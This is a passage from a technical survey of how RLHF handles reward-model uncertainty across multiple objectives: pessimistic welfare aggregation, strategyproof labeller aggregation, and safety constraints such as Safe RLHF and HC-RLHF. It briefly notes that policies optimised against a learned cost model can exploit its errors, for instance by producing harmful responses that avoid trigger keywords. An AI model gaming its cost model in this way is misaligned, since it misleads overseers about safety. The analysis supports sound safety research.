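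When the policy optimises a weighted sum of rewards, the relevant σ² is the error variance of that sum, so this argument also favours adding the rewards before penalising them. The argument holds only if errors are independent across responses. It also describes the exact optimum, which training may not reach. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests on safety and summarisation, PPO and group relative policy optimisation both gained much less reward than the theoretical maximum for the same KL divergence.

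A developer will probably have to tune the coefficient λ by checking trained policies against fresh human judgements. Coste and colleagues found that many reasonable values of λ worked well, which makes tuning easier with one objective. With several objectives, a value that suits one set of weights may not suit another, because the penalty depends on the squares of the weights. For example, raising the weight on harmlessness from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the contribution of its score by 1.6 and that of its variance by 2.56.

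## Carrying confidence sets through a welfare function

Theorists have tried to use confidence sets to derive the amount of caution from the data, instead of tuning a penalty coefficient. A confidence set contains every reward parameter that remains plausible at a stated probability, such as 95%, and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A pessimistic developer judges each policy by the least favourable parameters in the set.

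In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024, since revised) apply this idea to several parties who want different things. (This is a different team from the one behind *Panacea*.) A party is a person or group whose preferences stay the same across prompts, and the data record which party made each comparison. They fit a separate reward for each party, put a confidence set around each reward, and combine the parties' rewards only at the end. The mathematics is the same if the parties are objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

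### Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare

A welfare function turns the values a policy has for several parties into one number. Let V_m be the average reward that party m gets from the policy, and let there be M parties. The three standard choices are:

- utilitarian: (V₁ + … + V_M)/M
- Nash: (V₁ × … × V_M)^(1/M)
- egalitarian: min(V₁, …, V_M)

The family [(V₁^α + … + V_M^α)/M]^(1/α) gives the average at α = 1, the Nash product as α approaches 0, and the minimum as α falls towards −∞. The lower α is, the more the rule favours whoever is worst off. The average is utilitarian welfare, a weighted sum with equal weights. The other two are not linear, so errors in the rewards can matter even to a risk-neutral developer.

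Zhong and colleagues give a small example of why the parties should stay separate until the end. Half the population prefers A to B to C, and the other half has the opposite ranking:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer discards the party labels, the comparisons for every pair of alternatives split 50 to 50. A single reward model then gives all three alternatives the same score, apart from random variation in the sample, which may lead the developer to choose A or C and leave one party with nothing. More data would not help, because the pooled comparisons don't show that B is a compromise. With the labels, the developer can learn both rewards and see that B gives each party 0.5.

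The labels help only if the welfare function uses them. Utilitarian welfare ties all three alternatives even when the developer knows both rewards exactly. The example also depends on the policy giving one fixed answer. A policy that answers A half the time and C half the time gives each party 0.5 on average, so Nash and egalitarian welfare rank it equal to B. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by considering only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. Language models normally sample their responses, so a developer who wants B itself would have to apply the welfare function to each response rather than to each party's average reward.

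### From comparisons to a pessimistic policy

As in a Bayesian last layer, party m's reward is linear in a frozen embedding φ(x, y), here a list of d features:

R_m(x, y) = θ_m · φ(x, y) + C₀.

The constant C₀ is the same for every party and keeps all the values positive, which Nash welfare requires. Each party has its own parameters θ_m, but Zhong and colleagues assume they all have the form θ_m = Uα_m. U is a d × r matrix shared by all parties, and α_m is a list of r numbers specific to party m (unrelated to the α of the welfare family). So all parties judge responses by the same r qualities but weigh them differently.

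The developer fits U and all the α_m together by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. Every party's comparisons help to find the shared qualities, but only a party's own comparisons determine how it weighs them. With 1,000 features, 5 shared qualities and 100 parties, the developer estimates about 5,500 numbers, compared with 100,000 when fitting each party separately.

Next comes a confidence set for each party. Let Σ_m be the average, over party m's comparisons, of the matrix (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀))(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀))ᵀ. It is large in directions in which the compared responses often differed and small where they rarely did. The set contains every θ for which

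√[(θ − θ̂_m)ᵀ Σ_m (θ − θ̂_m)] ≤ Γ,

where θ̂_m is the fitted value and Γ is a radius that shrinks as data accumulate. Geometrically this is an ellipsoid, stretched out in the directions that the comparisons hardly tested.

For every candidate policy, the developer then finds the combination of parameters, one from each party's set, that makes welfare lowest. The algorithm returns the policy for which this worst case is best. In the Nash version,

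π̂ = argmax over π of min over θ₁, …, θ_M of (V₁ × … × V_M)^(1/M).

The inner minimisation is simpler than it looks. Welfare never falls when a party's value rises, and the sets are separate, so the worst combination consists of each party's own worst case. Leaving aside a limit on the length of θ, party m's lowest plausible value is

V̂_m(π) − Γ · √[φ̄ᵀ Σ_m⁻¹ φ̄],

where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses. The developer subtracts a margin from each party's value, then applies the welfare function.

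To see the effect, suppose one party cares only about helpfulness and another only about harmlessness. Response A has values of 2.0 and 0.6 with margins of 0.2 and 0.4, and response B has values of 1.2 and 1.2 with margins of 0.1:

| | A, estimated | A, worst case | B, estimated | B, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 2.0, 0.6 | 1.8, 0.2 | 1.2, 1.2 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Utilitarian | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
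| Nash | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Egalitarian | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

Pessimism changes the utilitarian choice from A to B and widens B's lead under the other two rules.

This is the "penalise first, then add" procedure again, so under utilitarian welfare it doesn't account for the parties' errors cancelling. If 100 parties had independent errors and equal margins, the margin on their average would need to be only a tenth as wide as the algorithm makes it. Fitting U jointly makes the errors somewhat correlated, so the width needed is between a tenth of the algorithm's margin and all of it. Under egalitarian welfare the errors don't cancel, so separate margins are appropriate.

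### The bound and its symbols

Suboptimality is the welfare a policy loses compared with the best policy available. Zhong and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · C* · √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J | welfare calculated with the true rewards |
| π*, π̂ | the best deterministic policy, and the one the algorithm picks |
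| n | comparisons from each party (the smallest number, if they differ) |
| M | number of parties |
| d | number of features |
| r | number of shared qualities |
| δ | probability that the guarantee fails |
| C* | how poorly the data cover the best policy's responses |

The proof splits the loss, J(π*) − J(π̂), into the sum of three differences: J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) and Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), where Ĵ is worst-case welfare. The second can't be positive because π̂ maximises Ĵ. If the true parameters lie inside the confidence sets, the third can't be positive either, because worst-case welfare is then no higher than true welfare. The loss is therefore at most the first difference, which reflects the developer's uncertainty about the best policy. Pessimism thus removes the need for good data on every policy that might seem attractive.

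The coverage coefficient C* measures that remaining uncertainty. It is the largest value, across parties, of √[φ̄*ᵀ Σ_m⁻¹ φ̄*], where φ̄* is the best policy's average feature vector. Suppose φ̄* has length 1. If party m's comparisons have an average squared difference of 0.25 in the direction of φ̄*, the party's value is 2. If the average is only 0.01, the value is 10, and the party needs 25 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Because C* is a maximum, one party with poor data weakens the guarantee for everyone. A developer might respond by collecting more judgements from that party. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses the related problem of allocating human feedback among groups, using a welfare function to decide the allocation.

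Whether sharing data helps depends on the number of parties, M. If d = 1,000 and r = 5, then r² is 25 and d r² log d is about 173,000, ignoring constants and the log(M/δ) term. The sum r² + (d r² log d)/M is about 1,750 with 100 parties and about 200 with 1,000. The corresponding term for a party fitted alone is d, or 1,000, so by these bounds sharing helps only above about 177 parties. With 1,000 parties, each would need about a fifth as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

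This upper bound is probably loose, though. In a simulation from the same paper, with 24 features, 3 shared qualities and 24 parties, the bound's main terms come to about 38 with sharing and 24 without, so the bound gives no reason to share. Yet the joint method lost less Nash welfare than separate fitting at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. The parameter counts, 5,500 against 100,000, also suggest that sharing should help well before there are 177 parties. Zhong and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a worst-case loss smaller than about C*√(r/n), which is far below their own upper bound.

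The theorem's requirement that n be much larger than d + log(M/δ) is harder to dismiss. It means every party must supply far more comparisons than there are features, however many parties share the work. According to *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024), the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, had 4,096 units in its last layer. With those units as features, each party would have to make many times 4,096 comparisons.

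The bound has the same form for utilitarian and egalitarian welfare, so it can't help a developer choose between the rules. There is also a guarantee of approximate Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other deterministic policy can raise one party's value by more than a fraction τ without lowering another's. But τ is proportional to M times the square root in the bound, so this guarantee is weaker when there are many parties, which is also when sharing is worthwhile.

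The theory also doesn't fully remove the need for tuning. Γ has the same form as the square root in the bound, multiplied by an unspecified constant K, so a developer must choose K to run the algorithm.

The simulation provides little evidence about pessimism itself. It had 3 prompts with 9 possible responses each, and the parties fell into three clusters with different preferences. The comparison methods used best-guess rewards without confidence sets, so the joint method's advantage over separate fitting could come entirely from sharing data. Every party also compared all eight other responses with a reference response on every prompt, and pessimism matters least when coverage is that even. The evidence about pooling is clearer. Two versions that discarded the party labels, one of which gave every party equal total weight, still had a substantial welfare loss no matter how much data they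 used.

### Linear rewards and known parties

The confidence sets are valid only if each party's reward is linear in the frozen features. If it isn't, the model is misspecified, and more data may shrink the set until it excludes the truth. Developers who fine-tune the whole reward model also change the features, and the theorem doesn't cover that. Zhong and colleagues list more general reward models as future work.

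They drop scores altogether in an extension for preferences that run in a cycle, like those of the physicians comparing three answers. For each pair of responses, the developer averages the parties' margins of preference and subtracts a confidence width, which is larger for pairs that some party has seldom compared. These values are the payoffs in a two-player game, and the policy is the mixture of responses that does best against the strongest opponent. With all three preferences at 69% and plenty of data, the policy would give each answer a third of the time, and no alternative would beat it on average. However, the method can't handle open-ended text, because it needs a finite list of prompts and responses with enough comparisons of the relevant pairs.

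The data must also record which party each labeller belongs to. Lee and colleagues relax this requirement by describing each labeller with a list of characteristics u, such as age and education, and modelling the reward as uᵀΘφ(x, y), where Θ is a matrix of rank r. With 20 characteristics, 1,000 features and r = 5, the main term in their bound is 5,100, against 20,000 for a method that ignores the shared structure. They also choose policies pessimistically, and report smaller losses than existing methods on simulated data and on PersonalLLM, a benchmark that uses different reward models to represent different preferences. They mainly aim to tailor answers to particular users, so they don't address how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Their method also assumes that the recorded characteristics explain the disagreement.

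### A constant that can change the winner

The arbitrary constant C₀ in a party's scores doesn't affect training on a single reward, but it does affect Nash welfare, which multiplies the parties' scores. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different values of C₀ may lead to different policies, and their guarantees hold only for the value the developer fixed in advance.

In the earlier example, if the developer adds c to both parties' values, Nash welfare is (2.0 + c)(0.6 + c) for A and (1.2 + c)² for B. B scores higher when c is below 1.2, and A scores higher when it is above. As c grows, Nash welfare behaves more and more like the plain average. The theory requires the constant, C₀, to exceed the absolute value of any possible raw score. Since A's raw helpfulness is 2.0, C₀ must exceed 2. A constant that large keeps the product well defined, but it also makes Nash welfare rank A above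 the more balanced B, as utilitarian welfare does.

A smaller constant has a different drawback. Nash welfare rises at a rate of (Nash welfare)/(M·V_m) per unit of party m's value, so when V_m is close to zero, a small error in the reward causes a large error in welfare.

The constant also undermines the main attraction of Nash welfare, which is that multiplying one party's values by a positive number doesn't change the winner. This property solves the problem of reward models with different scales only if the constant is multiplied along with the raw scores. Suppose C₀ is 7 and A wins narrowly, with a product of 68.4 against B's 67.2. If the raw harmlessness scores are five times as large and C₀ is still 7, B wins by 106.6 to 90.

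Zhong and colleagues describe one remedy but don't analyse it. They measure each party's value relative to a fallback, which is what the party would get without an agreement. If the fallback is the reference model's responses to the same prompts, the constant cancels and comparisons can determine the rest. The developer would then have to find a policy that beats the reference model for every party, and such a policy may not exist.

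### Labellers who exaggerate

The theory assumes honest feedback. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a labeller who understands the method can gain by lying, even with unlimited data. Suppose responses have two features. Labeller 1 cares only about the first and labeller 2 only about the second, and the system maximises their average value:

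| | Labeller 1's value | Labeller 2's value | Sum, both honest | Sum, labeller 1 lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Response Q | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, the system chooses P. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, P appears to be worth nothing to them. The system then chooses Q, which raises labeller 1's true value from 0.5 to 0.75.

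Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one dishonest labeller reduces welfare from nearly its maximum to nearly zero. All the other labellers mildly prefer one response. The dishonest labeller slightly prefers another, which is rich in a feature that nobody values, and makes it win by claiming to care intensely about that feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a strong preference is a consistent one, so a labeller can exaggerate just by choosing the same way every time. The scope for this seems to shrink when people can't report strength at all. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that if labellers can misreport only which response they prefer, ordinary RLHF converges to a voting rule that gives them no reason to lie.

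A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, by which any strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must let one voter decide. Suppose that voter's favourite is worthless to everyone else, while another option is almost as good for that voter and excellent for the rest. The rule then forgoes nearly all the available welfare.

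The pessimistic median is a proposed compromise. The developer fits each labeller's parameters separately and builds a confidence set for each labeller. For every combination of parameters from these sets, the developer takes the median weight of each feature across labellers. Each policy is scored by the lowest value that any of these medians would give it, and the developer picks the policy with the highest score. The median resists exaggeration. If three labellers weight a feature at 1, 2 and 9, raising the 9 to 90 moves the mean from 4 to 31 but leaves the median at 2.

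One way around the impossibility result is to assume that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the rest. Then only the sign of each median matters, and a labeller can't trade influence over one feature for influence over another. The assumption is unlikely to hold for the features of a language model, where making an answer more detailed also changes its length, tone and risk.

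Under that assumption, the most a labeller can gain by lying is proportional to κ√(d/n), up to logarithmic terms. The factor κ is a coverage coefficient like C*, but it covers every policy rather than only the best one, because a lie could steer the system towards any of them. The bound on welfare loss has two terms. The first, √(d log(k/δ)/k), comes from using a median in place of an average. The second, k√((d + log(k/δ))/n) times a coverage coefficient, comes from estimation error. With d = 1,000 features, k = 10,000 labellers and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 1.1 before constants. The second, leaving out its coverage coefficient, falls below 1 only when n reaches about 100 billion comparisons per labeller. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments that might show better performance in practice.

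The first part also requires the population median to equal the population mean, a condition the proof leaves out. The proof assumes that labellers' parameters come from a distribution without heavy tails, but this doesn't ensure that the median approaches the mean. Suppose 70% of labellers weigh a feature at −0.1 and 30% weigh it at 1. The mean is 0.23 and the median is −0.1, however many labellers there are. The median rule would minimise a feature that raises average welfare, because the median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority cares.

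Taking the median can also underuse expertise. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies labellers who report probabilities over many rounds, and proves that a median rule's average loss never falls to zero, because the rule doesn't come to rely on the most accurate labeller. This matters more when labellers are estimating a fact than when they want different things.

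### Turning a welfare function into weighted sums

Pessimistic welfare optimisation is also hard to compute, and changing the welfare function requires retraining. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) reduces the problem to a series of weighted sums, which existing methods can optimise efficiently.

Near any given policy, a weighted sum can approximate a welfare function, with the welfare function's slopes as the weights. Under Nash welfare, each party's weight is proportional to 1/V_m, so values of 2.0 and 0.6 give weights of 0.23 and 0.77. *FairDICE* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning from fixed datasets in general, found that optimising a welfare function gave the same solution as a weighted sum with the right implicit weights, and that Nash welfare fell when random noise disturbed those weights. Because the weights depend on the learned values, a reward error affects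 them too. If the second value is really 0.3 rather than 0.6, the correct weights are 0.13 and 0.87.

Xiong and Singh find suitable weights step by step. The developer first defines a target set containing every reward vector with welfare of at least c. For egalitarian welfare with c = 1, this means every vector whose scores are all at least 1. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Train or construct a policy for the current weighted sum.
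2. Estimate its average reward on each objective, less the KL penalty.
3. Average this vector with those from earlier rounds, and find the nearest point in the target set.
4. Use the direction from the average to that point as the next weights.

If the average so far is (1.5, 0.6), the nearest point in the example's target set is (1.5, 1.0), so the next round optimises the second objective alone. If the average is (0.7, 0.6), the nearest point is (1, 1), so the next round weights the two objectives 0.43 and 0.57. The final policy is an equal mixture of every round's policy. It meets the target on average, but individual responses may not be balanced. If several groups have different welfare functions, the developer can aim for the overlap of their target sets or minimise a combination of the distances to those sets.

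Uncertainty enters when the developer fits the rewards. With a fixed dataset, the algorithm chooses parameters that minimise

(best achievable weighted sum, less the KL penalty) + η · (prediction loss on the comparisons).

The algorithm therefore selects rewards that fit the data but predict low value. When the system can collect new comparisons, the sign of the first term changes, and the algorithm selects rewards that predict high value. The policy then tries responses that might be good, and labellers' judgements correct any overestimates.

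If each prediction loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, the offline version of the algorithm lowers a policy's weighted sum by (w₁²σ₁² + … + w_m²σ_m²)/(2η), where σᵢ² is the variance of the policy's estimated average score on objective i. This is the variance penalty for a sum whose errors are independent, so it allows for some cancellation between errors, unlike separate confidence sets. However, the guarantee requires comparisons that cover every direction of the feature space, which is a stricter condition than C*, which concerns only the best policy. The error has one term proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons and another that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

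The experiments did not include this pessimism. Xiong and Singh trained three seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies on off-the-shelf reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They then combined the policies with Shi and colleagues' decoding method over seven rounds, estimating average rewards from 100 samples. They measured the distance from the target set, where lower is better, for five sets of weights and a welfare function with an exponent of 0.5. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the distance for projection was 0.015 to 0.229, against 0.079 to 1.137 for decoding with fixed weights and 0.078 to 1.153 for parameter averaging. For harmlessness and humour, three of the five results were almost level with fixed-weight decoding, and one of those was slightly worse. This measure favours projection, because it was the only method that aimed at the target set.

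Optimising the welfare function directly gave the worst results in nearly every case. Some scores were negative, which the formula can't handle, so Xiong and Singh replaced them with zero. They suggest that this left the training algorithm with no signal for improving those scores. The arbitrary zero point therefore causes problems in practice as well as in theory.

Projection had mixed results against a method that directly maximises the lowest reward. Its lower score was 0.034 against the other method's −0.135 for harmlessness and helpfulness, but 1.097 against 1.146 for harmlessness and humour. With two groups, it came closer to the target in seven of ten comparisons. These results support projection as a way to optimise a non-linear rule that takes little compute when the reward scores are taken as exact. Nobody has yet published a test of whether carrying confidence sets through a welfare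 function improves a trained language model.

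## Safety constraints with a confidence margin

With a weighted sum, and with most welfare functions, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for extra harm. Some developers instead set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. They train a cost model, which is a harmlessness model with the sign reversed, so more harmful responses score higher. They require the policy's average cost to stay below the limit.

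### Safe RLHF

The best-known version is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, write its objective as

maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[ĉ(x, y)] ≤ d,

where ĉ is the learned cost and d is the limit, often zero. To solve this, the developer trains on r̂ − λĉ and adjusts λ along the way, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The result is still a weighted sum, but the limit determines the weights.

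Suppose each cost is 1 minus the harmlessness score, so response A has a cost of 0.4 and response B has a cost of −0.2. With a cost limit of zero and no KL penalty, the best policy gives A a third of the time and B otherwise. The corresponding λ is 1.33, which is equivalent to a helpfulness weight of 0.43, the weight at which A and B tied in the original weighted sum.

A safety constraint depends on where zero falls on the cost scale, which is arbitrary. If the limit is zero, multiplying every cost by five makes no difference, but adding a constant to every cost changes which policies are allowed. Safe RLHF therefore also collects a safe or unsafe label for each response, and adds terms to the cost model's loss that push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

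The constraint treats the learned costs as exact. Suppose A's true cost is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. The policy that gives A a third of the time has a true average cost of either −0.13 or 0.13, so it exceeds the limit half the time. A developer who cares only about expected cost can accept that, but one who wants the limit to hold with 90% probability must cut A's share to a fifth. The argument for using averages fails here because the probability of exceeding a limit is not linear in the cost.

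A policy can also meet a limit on average cost while producing many harmful responses. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy whose average cost was −0.58 over 10,000 responses, with a standard deviation of 16.70. That average met the limit of zero, but if the costs were roughly normal, about 49% of the responses exceeded it.

### HC-RLHF step by step

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical margin to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, is meant to return a policy with an average cost above d with probability at most δ. It has four steps:

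1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train a candidate policy on the training set to maximise helpfulness, subject to (average cost) + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d.
3. Generate a response to each of the m prompts in the safety set, score the responses with the cost model, and compute the upper confidence bound U = c̄ + t · s/√m. Here c̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the m costs, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.
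4. Return the policy if U ≤ d. Otherwise report "No Solution Found".

(The printed algorithm compares U with zero, which is correct only when d is zero.)

The margin in the second step guards against the winner's curse, since training checks the cost on the same prompts again and again. The multiplier is

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_m/√m,

where B is the batch size and t_B and t_m are the t quantiles for samples of those sizes. Chittepu and colleagues chose the 4 and the 2 because they worked well in practice. With δ = 0.1, a batch of 128 and a safety set of 4,000, K is about 0.50. The margin in the final test is only 0.02 standard deviations, so training aims far below the limit that the test enforces.

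For an example of the test, suppose the limit is zero, δ is 0.1, and the candidate's costs average −0.10 with a standard deviation of 1.2:

| Prompts in the safety set | Margin | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.155 | 0.055 | No solution found |
| 400 | 0.077 | −0.023 | Return the policy |
| 4,000 | 0.024 | −0.076 | Return the policy |

The 10% is the greatest chance that an unsafe candidate passes. The share of returned policies that are unsafe can be higher, and it reaches 100% if every candidate is unsafe. The guarantee covers only one attempt. A candidate just above the limit passes about 10% of the time, so a developer who tests ten such candidates on fresh prompts has about a 65% chance of passing at least one.

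Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the developer might go back to the base model when no candidate passes. They define this outcome as safe, but the base model may be worse than the rejected candidate. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the model before preference training had an average cost of 10.63.

### Experiments with three small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with both Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for each. GPT-4o mini then compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts:

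| Model and question | HC-RLHF wins | Tie | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

They report a similar pattern for Qwen2-1.5B but don't give the figures. The leads in helpfulness are too large to be explained by chance. The leads in harmlessness are less convincing, since chance would produce gaps of that size about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen.

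Oddly, helpfulness improved more clearly than harmlessness. When the cost model rated both methods' responses safe, HC-RLHF's response received the higher reward-model score 70.2% of the time with Llama and 92.2% with Qwen2.5-3B. A tighter constraint can't raise the highest achievable reward, so the gain probably comes from some other difference between the training runs.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 data points, δ = 0.1 and a limit of zero. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and all 30 met the limit on a large held-out dataset. This result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just below the guaranteed maximum of 10%. But the safety test never rejected a candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that the test can stop an unsafe one.

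They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met those of −9 and −12, as one would expect from a method designed to stay well below its limit.

### How a biased cost model passes the test

In all these results, "safe" means safe according to the learned cost model. The theorem is about the average of ĉ, so it covers the error from testing on a finite sample of prompts and responses, but not the difference between ĉ and the true cost. Chittepu and colleagues discuss two other assumptions, but not errors in the cost model. The first is that the sample average is normally distributed, which they can replace with the weaker assumption that costs are bounded. The second is that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in training.

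Suppose a policy's true average cost is 0.20, above the limit of zero, but the cost model underestimates it by 0.30. The learned costs then average −0.10, as in the table above. With the same standard deviation of 1.2, this unsafe policy passes 32% of the time with 100 prompts, 65% with 400 and more than 99.9% with 4,000. A larger safety set makes this mistake more likely because it shrinks the confidence margin without correcting the cost model's bias.

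The winner's curse tends to create this kind of bias during training. With independent normal errors of standard deviation σ in the costs, the earlier formula gives an underestimate of λσ²/β. At λ = 1 and β = 0.1 (the KL penalty in the HC-RLHF experiments), a standard deviation of only 0.17 causes an underestimate of about 0.3. Running the safety test on new prompts doesn't reveal the problem, because the test uses the same cost model that the policy learned to exploit.

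The cost model's zero point is also arbitrary, because HC-RLHF leaves out Safe RLHF's safe and unsafe labels and trains the model only on comparisons. Subtracting 1 from every cost would lower U by 1 without changing any comparison, so whether a policy meets a limit of 0 or −12 depends partly on where the zero happened to fall in training.

A developer could avoid both problems by having people label the responses in the safety test. If they found no unsafe response among 230, the developer could state with 90% confidence that these labellers would call fewer than 1% of the policy's responses to such prompts unsafe. The labellers could still be wrong, but the policy wasn't trained to exploit their mistakes directly.

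### Errors in a real cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) had experts check the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy. The cost model rated 94 of them safe, and the experts judged 8 of those unsafe. Most of its errors were safe responses that it rated unsafe, since the experts confirmed at least 714 of the 1,000 as safe. Words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" strongly affected its ratings, even in refusals.

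False alarms like these would make HC-RLHF reject safe policies, which is less dangerous than accepting unsafe ones. But Pandit and colleagues warn that a model that relies on keywords can also miss harmful responses that avoid them, and training a policy to lower the model's cost scores encourages such responses.

Pandit and colleagues propose a competing cost model, a classifier trained directly on safe and unsafe labels. It classified 786 of the same responses as safe, of which the experts judged 72 (9.2%) unsafe. The corresponding rate for the Safe RLHF model was 8.5%, so the classifier's advantage is that it correctly identifies far more of the safe responses. Their training method adds a fixed penalty whenever the average learned cost exceeds the limit. The "certifiable" part is a bound on how far the learned cost can exceed that limit, so this is also a point-estimate method.

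### Adding cost-model uncertainty to the margin

A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that uses an ensemble or a posterior for the cost model in a constraint of this kind. The ensemble penalties that Hahami and colleagues analyse would carry over with the sign reversed, so that disagreement among the ensemble members raises the estimated cost.

The safety test could also include this uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble's disagreement suggests that the policy's average cost is uncertain by 0.15. If this error is normal and independent of the sampling error, the bound for 4,000 prompts becomes

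−0.10 + 1.28 · √(0.15² + 1.2²/4,000) ≈ 0.09,

and the policy fails. More prompts shrink only the second term under the root, so the developer would need a better cost model to pass. Errors that all the members share would still go unnoticed.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) gives the closest published result, a theoretical bound on how far a policy's true cost can exceed the limit. The bound includes a term for the error in learning costs from comparisons. This term shrinks as the comparisons cover more of the relevant responses, including those of the best policy and of every policy produced during training.

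This result is hard to use in practice because the theory treats every prompt-response pair as unrelated to every other. Under this assumption, a comparison of two answers about explosives provides no information about a third answer that differs from one of them by a single word. The algorithm also doesn't add a safety margin. In a version that collects new comparisons, Du and colleagues do the opposite and steer the policy towards poorly covered responses to learn about them.

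*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that the constraint limits only the average cost. Suppose 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 15. The average is −0.3, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is very harmful. The paper replaces the limit with stochastic dominance, which requires the trained policy to exceed any given cost level no more often than a reference policy does. Adding a constant to every cost doesn't affect this comparison, so the arbitrary zero point no longer matters. But the constraint addresses how costs vary across responses, not errors in the cost model, so a harmful response that the model underrates still counts as harmless.

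### Thresholds on secondary objectives

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply constraints without a cost model. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective and, for each of the others, sets a minimum probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's response to a comparison response. A minimum of 0.5 for harmlessness means that labellers would prefer the policy's response on harmlessness at least half the time, whereas a cost of zero may have no definite meaning. A policy that meets this minimum could still be dangerous if the comparison responses are dangerous.

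Agnihotri and colleagues note that these probabilities come from a finite dataset and may be wrong, so they constrain a lower bound instead of the estimate. An adversary reweights the responses to make the average look as bad as possible, but the reweighted distribution must stay within a KL divergence of ε from the original. If v is what a response contributes to the average, the lower bound is

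max over χ ≥ 0 of { −χ log E[exp(−v/χ)] − χε }.

The first term is the entropic effective reward, with χ in place of β. Here the developer chooses ε, and the optimisation finds χ.

Suppose half the responses contribute 0.9 and half contribute 0.3, for an average of 0.6. With ε = 0.02, the adversary can give the worse half 60% of the weight, which lowers the average to 0.54. An ordinary 90% confidence bound would give the same margin with about 41 independent responses. With 4,000 responses, ε would have to be about 0.0002 to match the confidence bound, but the formula doesn't tie ε to the amount of data. If every response contributed 0.6, the lower bound would stay at 0.6 however few judgements that value was based on.

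MOPO therefore guards against sampling error, by an amount the developer has to choose, but does not represent uncertainty about the preferences themselves. The loss printed for the practical algorithm has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would produce an upper bound instead of a lower one. This may be a misprint, but anyone implementing the method should check it.

Because suitable minimums are unknown in advance, MOPO periodically resets each one to a fraction of what a recent policy achieved, so they aren't fixed safety limits either. If that fraction is 0.9 and each policy only just meets its minimum, a minimum of 0.6 falls to 0.54 after one reset and 0.49 after two. A developer with a firm limit on harm would have to turn off the resets.

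In a test with three objectives on Zephyr-7B, MOPO scored higher than PARM, a method that takes the user's weights as an input, on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17), but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23). With OpenChat-3.5 and two objectives, MOPO scored higher on both helpfulness (0.43 against 0.38) and harmlessness (0.41 against 0.37). All these scores came from off-the-shelf reward models. The comparisons are between whole methods, so they don't show how much the lower bound contributed.

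## Uncertainty in methods that train directly on preference pairs

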